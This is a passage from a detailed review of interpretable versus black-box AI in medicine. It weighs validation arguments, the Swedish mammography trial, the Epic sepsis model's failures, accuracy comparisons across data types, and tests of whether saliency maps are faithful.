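The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. But plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, a theory that clinical trials eventually disproved. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group.

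London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, tested results are a better guide than explanations. He adds that clinicians' own judgement is often opaque, since an experienced doctor may be unable to say which facts about a patient led to a decision. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to follow would be putting patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". For example, if a black box found 85 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable model found 80, choosing the interpretable model would mean missing five more cancers in every 100.

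This argument is persuasive only where black-box models are more accurate than interpretable ones, which Rudin denies is the case for most data from patients' records. The historical examples also support testing more than they support doing without explanations, because the surgeons went wrong by relying on a theory nobody had tested.

London also responds to the pneumonia study, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. He points out that the model correctly predicted what its data could show, which was how likely each patient was to die given the usual care. It was wrong only as a guide to who could go without that care. He would therefore restrict each model to the task for which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. London diagnoses the problem well, but the study's researchers noticed it because they could read the model's rule about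 asthma. Without that rule, they might have discovered the fault through the deaths of asthmatics in a trial that sent low-risk patients home.

### False understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post hoc explanations, such as a SHAP chart beside each sepsis alarm, might make doctors feel that they understand a model better when they don't. Like Rudin, the paper objects that these explanations may not show how the model reached its output, and it calls the result "ersatz understanding". This may be worse than admitted ignorance, because people readily turn a few listed factors into a story and become overconfident in it.

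Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. An explanation only approximates the function that produced the output, so it could lead an investigator to the wrong cause. A modern system may combine several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation. If regulators accepted only models that a simple explanation fits well, developers might have to give up the most accurate models for scans and genetic sequences.

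They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a clear procedure. For most other uses, they want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting clinicians change a patient's data and see how the output changes, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation, one of the methods they criticise.

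In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous internal and external validation a more direct way to achieve those goals and caution against requiring explanations. As Holm quotes them, validation should cover "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" and show that patients' outcomes improve.

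Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk she gave in 2020, records her view that people should use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond medicine. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly 50 researchers including Ghassemi, call for verification in place of post hoc explanation. Qualified experts would systematically check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. Users could rely on the system because it worked consistently, without feeling that they understood it. The group does not extend its criticism to interpretable models and accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

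Some model outputs are easier to verify than others. If a network marks a mass on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at it and a biopsy can show whether it is cancer. But a doctor has to act on a sepsis forecast before anyone can check it, and even the outcome may not show whether the forecast was right. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been false, or the treatment may have worked.

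### Can reliability justify a decision?

The philosophical defence of validation is reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the person who holds it can't explain the process, as with most laboratory results. Grote describes the medical version, which he attributes to London and to Durán and Jongsma, as an argument from consistency. The argument is that medicine accepts not knowing how a drug works once studies have established its benefit, so it should accept not knowing how a model works on the same terms.

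The doctor does not have to examine the evidence personally. Babic and colleagues note that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They can reasonably trust an approved drug because other experts have scrutinised it, and they could trust a model on the same grounds.

A process can be reliable for patients in general but unreliable for a particular patient, which is a problem for reliabilism. Suppose the sepsis model classifies 90% of all patients correctly but only 60% of those taking steroids. A doctor who knew only the first figure would be far too confident about the man taking steroids. If researchers had never analysed steroid users separately, nobody would know the second figure. The model's reliability can justify a belief about this man only if the doctor has some reason to think he resembles the patients for whom the model works.

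Holm accepts that validation may justify a clinician in believing a prediction, but objects that decisions shared with patients need more. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a black box ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Telling her that the system is very accurate would not explain why this operation offers better prospects than the alternatives. A post hoc explanation might not tell her either. A chart of the inputs that most affected the ranking would help her less than the expected survival and side effects for each option, which come from clinical studies.

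### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for the Validation View comes from breast cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds that AI's benefits in detecting abnormalities are best supported in mammography and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled about 106,000 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, radiologists worked with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

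Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software labelled roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

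Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* after waiting until they could count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. The table combines their results with those of Hernström and colleagues and a count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

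| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% rise, and the result narrowly met that condition.

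The share of cancers found at screening rises with every extra cancer screening finds, whether or not that cancer would ever have caused symptoms. With AI the share was 80.5%, from 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save lives, but treating one that would never have come to light does only harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the low-grade, non-invasive kind least likely to become dangerous did not increase. The trial's main outcome was interval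 cancers, not deaths.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image and score each one, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had nearly finished reading. The marks showed where to look but did not explain the risk score. Transpara is a neural network trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and the details of its training data are proprietary.

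The trial is therefore good evidence that a black box can improve care when experts can inspect what it has found. It is weaker evidence about predictions from blood tests and vital signs, where experts have no spot to look at. It also cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because no group of radiologists received them, and no group worked with the scores but without the marks.

The trial also tested how radiologists worked with the software. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to make radiologists more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI in other ways increased the number of cancers found by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in this trial. They suggest that differences in the software or in how radiologists used it might explain the gap. Measuring a model's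 accuracy on stored images would not show how the way radiologists use it affects the results.

Trials can also show that a promising use has no benefit. The LungIMPACT trial tested software that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue in English hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the trial covered 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation of why the software moved an X-ray up the queue would not have shown whether moving it led to a faster diagnosis.

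### The Epic sepsis model

Validation can also expose a weak product that is already in wide use. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health record vendor, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites had put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that an external validation in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. At these rates, the model would flag about 180 of every 1,000 inpatients, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and would miss about 44 others who had it.

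Later studies confirmed the poor result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three of them and found an average AUC of 0.65.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests several causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert that depends on the order. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model, and it was a black box mainly because it was proprietary. If Epic had published the weights, outsiders could have questioned the use of antibiotics as an input before any hospital switched the model on. The case therefore supports Rudin's complaint about secret models as well as the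 demand for validation.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new model is harder to follow and more accurate, but Epic also corrected faults in the old design, so the comparison does not show that the added complexity improved accuracy.

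Most of its alerts would still be false, because with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10–30% of the sepsis cases at each site. The study measured accuracy but not whether patients did better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after the external validation.

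### Averages and new hospitals

A trial may show an overall benefit even when a model harms a minority of patients. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Deaths fall from 90 to 70 among the 900 patients without asthma but rise from 5 to 15 among the 100 with asthma. Total deaths fall from 95 to 85, so the researchers report a success.

Researchers can look for such effects by analysing groups separately, if they think of the right groups and have enough patients. The Swedish trial did this for age and breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial could not analyse results by ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely record it.

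Grote argues that the comparison with drugs fails when a model moves to a new hospital, because evidence about a model's performance transfers less well than evidence about a drug's effect. The new hospital may label its data differently, treat different patients or use another make of camera. The first Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. With the second version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss many patients or raise far too many alarms.

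Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. This is sensible, but less convenient than the approach used for drugs, in which one set of trials serves the whole country. Hospitals would also have to repeat the validation as their patients and the software changed. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first participant to the full results, and a supplier could release several new versions in that time.

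### How few devices have been through trials

Most medical AI on the market has not met the standard that supporters of validation propose. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and three to studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 had a measure of accuracy or another indirect result as their main outcome. Nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity.

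The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in FDA documents, which would tend to miss trials run by universities after a device went on sale. But even if they missed nine out of ten trials, the great majority of devices would still have none.

There is some evidence that this lack of information matters. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found that those with missing information about their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Careless manufacturers might both document their studies badly and make worse products, so better paperwork alone might not prevent recalls.

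These figures weaken the Validation View as a reason for doctors to accept today's black boxes without explanation, because the evidence meant to replace explanation is usually missing. They do not refute the view itself, whose supporters regard this lack of evidence as the problem to solve.

### When to overrule the model

A trial compares groups of patients, but a doctor has to decide whether to follow a particular prediction. Grote objects that clinicians who don't know what a prediction depends on can't tell when to override it. The software labelled 655 examinations extra-high risk. The Swedish radiologists recalled about 255 of these women (38.9%) and overrode the label for the other 400. Hernström and colleagues credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low.

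The radiologists could overrule the software because they are trained to read the same images. The doctor with the sepsis alarm is in a harder position, since the model may have combined dozens of measurements in a way no one could reproduce at the bedside. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it learned from or limitations in its data. Validation studies can provide some of these warnings. If a study had found that the sepsis model did badly with patients on steroids, the software could display that beside the man's 38% risk. It would show no such warning for a patient whose circumstances the researchers had not thought to study.

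## Whether interpretable models are less accurate on medical data

London's argument for black boxes depends on their being more accurate than interpretable models. The results of direct comparisons differ between tables of measurements, images and free text.

### Tables of measurements

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that predicted a medical outcome with both logistic regression and a machine-learning method, such as a random forest or a neural network. The studies contained 282 comparisons of AUC. The reviewers rated a comparison as at low risk of bias only if it passed five checks, including whether both models had the same inputs and whether the researchers had validated them properly. In the 145 comparisons that passed, the average difference was zero. In the other 137,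 machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the scale log[AUC/(1 − AUC)], enough to turn an AUC of 0.80 into 0.85.

The finding of no difference is imprecise. Its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the machine-learning average could plausibly be between 0.77 and 0.83. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these did worse than the other methods, so the average for black boxes alone may have been slightly higher. However, only seven of the 71 studies checked whether logistic regression needed curves instead of straight lines. An additive model, which can fit curves, might have done better than logistic regression.

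In the pneumonia study, additive models were slightly more accurate than boosted trees, and a much larger comparison found almost no gap between interpretable and black-box models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested ten models on an American health survey with 442,067 respondents, 5.7% of whom reported a past heart attack. An additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs reached an AUC of 0.8430, and logistic regression reached 0.8405. The best black box, at 0.8440, was a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on many other tables so that it can make predictions on a new one without further training. It took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

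The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, improved every model by about 0.05. Both often follow a heart attack, so they would be little help in finding people with undiagnosed heart disease. The survey asked about past heart attacks, so its result may not carry over to predicting future ones.

Other studies found larger gaps. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) used 74 inputs to predict surgical outcomes. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.809–0.821 for logistic regression and a random forest.

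A worked example shows what a gap of about 0.03 could mean for patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 surgical patients will have a complication, and a hospital can choose between a black box with an AUC of 0.85 and an interpretable model with 0.82. Assume that each model's scores follow a normal curve among patients with complications and another, equally wide, among those without. The hospital sets each model's threshold so that 20% of the patients without complications get a false alarm. The share of complications found is then

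Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 0.84),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The black box finds 73 of the 100 patients and the interpretable model finds 67, so the interpretable model misses six more. Both raise 180 false alarms. If the hospital instead lowered the interpretable model's threshold until it also found 73, it would raise about 226 false alarms, or 46 more. With the gap of 0.001 from the heart attack survey, the black box would find only about one more person in every 500 who had had a heart attack.

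Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and two models with the same AUC can perform differently at a particular threshold, so a hospital should compare them at the threshold it plans to use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the additive model with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, in this way. Both models identified 85% of the people who had had a heart attack and correctly ruled one out for 68% of the others.

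Established scoring systems have trailed newer models by wider margins. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of diabetes prediction, cites a model with an AUC of 0.884, against 0.821 for the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score. In *A machine learning model for early risk stratification of 28-day mortality*, a new model ranked heart attack patients better than three established scores did. But those scores had been developed years earlier on other patients, so it would be fairer to compare the new model with a new score built from the same data. *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* describes a score of this kind, built by an algorithm called FasterRisk for patients receiving a heart pump. It uses seven inputs, and its predicted risk of death within 90 days ranges from 3.6% to 75%.

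There may be many such scores. *A framework and analytical exploration for a data-driven update*, which revised the SOFA score for organ failure, still found nearly optimal scores after removing most of the strongest inputs. This is what we would expect from the Rashomon argument.

### Calibration on tables

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a fair comparison also requires checking calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Christodoulou and colleagues found no discussion of calibration in 56 of the 71 studies they reviewed.

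Training can affect a model's calibration far more than the type of model does. In the heart attack survey, analysts trained most of the models with extra weight on the rare cases, which made the predicted risks wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, although the models still ranked people well. Without the extra weight, the error was 0.3 points for the additive model and 0.2 for a boosted-tree model.

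*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression that stays stable when there are few cases. It used simulated patients with known risks, because a real patient's true risk can't be observed. One of the foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, was about as well calibrated as logistic regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and better calibrated in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%. Another, TabICLv2, predicted an average risk of 2.3–2.4% when the true rate was 3%, even with 3,000 patients to learn from.

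Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random. The foundation models were clearly better calibrated than logistic regression in 25–38% of them and clearly worse in none. The additive model did badly on small samples. With 200 patients, its predictions were off by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 4 for logistic regression. Fitting curves takes more data than fitting straight lines, so a hospital with few patients may be better off with logistic regression.

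Using a model at a new hospital can reduce accuracy more than choosing the wrong type of model. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, boosted trees and logistic regression were statistically equivalent at predicting long intensive care stays after heart bypass surgery. The researchers chose the boosted trees, whose AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.645 on patients from other hospitals.

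### How a comparison can favour either side

A researcher can make either an interpretable model or a black box look better by comparing it with a weak baseline. Logistic regression without nonlinear terms and a twenty-year-old scoring sheet are both weak baselines for a new black box. The choice of black box also matters when testing an interpretable model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN beat XGBoost on 49 general datasets, with an average score of 0.854 against 0.828. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat a newer version of TabPFN by about 0.03 on two large databases of intensive care patients. An additive model could therefore seem more or less accurate than a black box depending on which one the researcher picked.

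Tuning, or adjusting a model's settings to suit the data, can also change which model ranks higher. *xRFM* (2025) ranks models on general datasets using Elo ratings, as in chess. With default settings, an additive model was rated 1238 and XGBoost 1198, so the additive model should win about 56% of their comparisons. After tuning, XGBoost led 1328 to 1254 and should win about 60%. Each rating is uncertain by roughly 30 points, so the additive model's 40-point lead could be due to chance, but XGBoost's 74-point lead probably is not. Tuning doesn't always help. In the surgical study, two tuned versions of XGBoost had AUCs of 0.827 and 0.839, below the 0.849 of an untuned boosted-tree program.

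Publication bias is harder to measure. People who invent a method have a reason to publish results from the datasets on which it beats other methods, and this applies to Rudin's group as much as to the developers of black boxes. Christodoulou and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding papers that introduced a new method. Small studies make the bias worse because their results vary so much. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). If journals prefer impressive results, a doctor who reads only the best-known papers will see more machine learning results near 0.98 than near 0.65.

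For tables with meaningful inputs, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. A good additive model often comes within about 0.01 of the best black box. The likely exceptions are problems that depend on combinations of three or more inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on these problems. Developers can't know in advance which kind they have, so they should fit an additive model first and adopt a black box only if it does clearly better on the same patients.

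### Images

The prototype network for mammograms, which compares parts of a breast mass with parts of earlier ones, matched an ordinary black-box network on one task and may have been slightly less accurate on another. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained both networks on the same images. In classifying the edge of a mass as sharp, blurred or spiky, the prototype network had an AUC of 0.951 and the black box 0.947. In predicting malignancy, the prototype network had an AUC of 0.84 and the black box 0.87, both below the radiologists' 0.91.

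This comparison partly answers Grote's question about how an unrestricted network would have done. But the malignancy test had only 75 images, and the confidence interval for the prototype network ran from 0.74 to 0.94, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also left out masses with obscured edges, which made up about half of their collection. If the gap is real, it may be because the ordinary network could estimate a woman's age from the density of her breast tissue. Age helps predict cancer, but it is not evidence about the mass.

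The prototype network also took up radiologists' time. They had to label the edge of every mass, and one of them marked the most informative parts of the edge on 30 images. An earlier version without such marks was accurate on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. With the marks, 94% of the area that best matched a prototype lay on the mass, but only 41% lay on the parts of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant. For Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network, the figures were 45% and 21%. A prototype of a spiky edge therefore usually responds to the mass, but often to something other than the spikes.

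The network's last step is easy for a radiologist to check. It multiplies the scores for sharp, blurred and spiky edges by −16, −10 and 6 and adds the results, so a blurred edge counts against cancer. Radiologists usually consider blurred edges suspicious, so they might question that weight. It may only mean that blurred masses in this small dataset were less dangerous than spiky ones.

Concept bottleneck models, which predict named findings and then use them to predict a diagnosis, have a more serious problem with meaning. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, built two such models to judge whether lung nodules were malignant. Each started from a foundation model for CT scans, estimated eight findings that radiologists use, such as how spiky the nodule is, and then combined these estimates with the nodule's size.

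On patients from another hospital, the interpretable models had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, compared with 0.60 and 0.67 for simple black-box classifiers using the same foundation models. However, the black boxes did not receive the nodule's size. Size alone had an AUC of 0.73, so the eight findings added essentially nothing to the ranking.

They were also poor estimates of what radiologists had seen. The better model explained 17% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of spikiness (spiculation), and close to none for calcification or roundness. A radiologist who read "spiculation: high" on the screen would take it as a description of the nodule, and would often be wrong. When Tushar and colleagues tested the better model on the nodules it had learned from, it seemed to explain 98% of the variation, so developers should test concepts on new images.

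One of the main attractions of concept bottleneck models is that users can correct a wrong concept by hand, but *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that such corrections do not consistently improve predictions on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tie each concept to a region of the image, so that a clinician can check whether the model is using the right part of the image. Their models were similar in accuracy to other concept bottleneck models, but this does not show how they compare with black boxes.

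The most accurate recent results come from networks that learn their own concepts. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) adds a layer of 144 learned concepts to DINOv3, a foundation model trained on ordinary photographs. Each concept adds evidence for one or more diagnoses, and the software groups the concepts into four to six scales, such as one running from immature to mature blood cells. The table compares this model with a black-box classifier built on the same foundation model, the prototype network ProtoViT, and the best published results. The figures for chest X-rays are AUCs multiplied by 100. The others are balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of images classified correctly for each diagnosis, averaged so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

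| Task | Black-box classifier on DINOv3 | ProtoViT | DDxBasis | Best published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76.4 | 76.6 | 86.1 | 85.3–87.5 |
| Blood cells | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.9–99.0 |
| Bone marrow cells | 70.1 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 71.4–75.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.2 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 82.3–84.4 |

DDxBasis is close to the best published results on skin lesions, ahead of them on both kinds of cells, and one to three points behind on chest X-rays. The published models were trained and tested differently, and some of the X-ray models used higher-resolution images or had been pretrained on other X-rays, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better. ProtoViT had an advantage because it retrained the whole foundation model for each task. Two prototype networks that left the foundation model unchanged scored lower than the black-box classifier in eight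 of ten results.

Learned concepts need no labels from doctors, but someone has to work out what they mean. Huang and colleagues named theirs afterwards with software that matches images to medical terms, and no clinicians have yet checked the names in a blinded test. Dermatologists had marked structures such as pigment networks on 2,590 skin lesions, and the model's six scales predicted these structures with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. This is encouraging but still a fairly weak match. One of the scales for chest X-rays mainly tracked the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which is not a finding about the patient.

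Starting from medical terms has its own drawbacks. In the same experiments, a model restricted to concepts written in words did worse than a simple linear classifier on bone marrow cells, because the software that scored the concepts could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for the cells' appearance. Another model came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays by adding a second, unexplained route from image to diagnosis. This route supplied 35–79% of the evidence behind the model's decisions, so the concepts may have played only a minor part in them.

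The best interpretable networks are now nearly as accurate as the best black boxes on several kinds of medical image, but only their last steps are interpretable, and the names of their concepts are often unreliable. A hospital that chose an interpretable network for mammograms could not rely on the evidence from the Swedish trial, which tested a black box.

### Free text and mixed records

A hospital record contains coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in the order they happened, along with notes in ordinary language. Most comparisons use only the coded entries. The simplest approach counts how often each code appears and gives the counts to a model such as logistic regression. The main alternatives are foundation models that process a patient's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sequence of words.

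*CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of hospital records, for a sequence model called CLMBR and several models based on counts. Which type does better depends on the prediction task.

| AUC | Sequence model | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stays, readmission and intensive care | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| New diagnoses within a year | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |

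Logistic regression scored 0.105 lower on the first group of tasks and 0.042 higher on the second. This may be because the need for intensive care depends on the order and timing of recent events, which counts mostly leave out. Some of the new diagnoses, such as coeliac disease, are rare, and a simple model may perform better with few examples.

Newer foundation models have also improved at predicting diagnoses. In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters beat the count-based models on four of six diseases. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) found that foundation models predicted cancer better than logistic regression and XGBoost. One foundation model predicted cancer better three years before diagnosis than XGBoost did one year before.

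*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with count-based models on EHRSHOT. One language model summarised each patient's coded history in plain English, and a second, smaller one made a prediction from the summary. Count-based models had the highest AUC on five of eight tasks and the language models on three. This is weak evidence for interpretable models. The count-based models were boosted trees and TabPFN, which are black boxes even though their inputs are easy to read. The language models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of 2026. They also worked from lists of codes rather than doctors' notes, where a language model should have its greatest advantage.

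None of these studies compared an interpretable model with a large language model on free text. A word-counting model has weights that people can inspect, but it would struggle with a note such as "no sign of infection, though the wound was red yesterday". *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* describes machine learning as clearly superior for both text and images, and there is currently little reason to disagree about text.

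As a compromise, a language model could extract findings from the notes into a table, and an additive model could make the prediction from the table. A doctor could check "wound red: yes" against the note in a few seconds, which is much easier than checking a spikiness score against a scan. But the prediction would ignore anything in the notes that the designers had not thought to ask for, and researchers would have to measure how much this reduced accuracy.

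## Whether explanations describe what the model computed and expose its faults

Black-box models are most clearly more accurate than interpretable ones on scans and free text, so hospitals are most likely to depend on post hoc explanations for these data. Such explanations are hard to check because the people who need them don't already know what the network computed. Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly, for example by randomizing the network's weights to see whether its heat maps change, or by planting a fault in the network to see whether the explanations expose it.

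### Scrambling the trained weights

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, erasing the learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output. At each step they compared the new map for a picture with the original.

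Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. They closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any mass, and a radiologist could easily take the result as evidence that a network had found the mass.

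In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same after the labels are shuffled cannot show how the pictures relate to their labels or, in the paper's example, how CT scans relate to diagnoses. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test too, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

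After scrambling, the positive and negative values in the integrated gradients maps soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the maps still looked much like the originals. They looked similar because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline the bright parts of a picture show through even if the gradients are random.

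A method that fails these tests can't be faithful, but one that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the weights in some way.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public chest X-ray datasets, one of 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one of 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. Experts had marked the abnormal areas in both datasets, and these markings were not used to train the networks.

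The researchers treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel belonged to the abnormality, and scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. A map scores 1 if every pixel inside the abnormality is hotter than every pixel outside it. A random map's score roughly equals the fraction of the image that the abnormality covers, which is only a few per cent for a small pneumothorax.

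| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the areas marked in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

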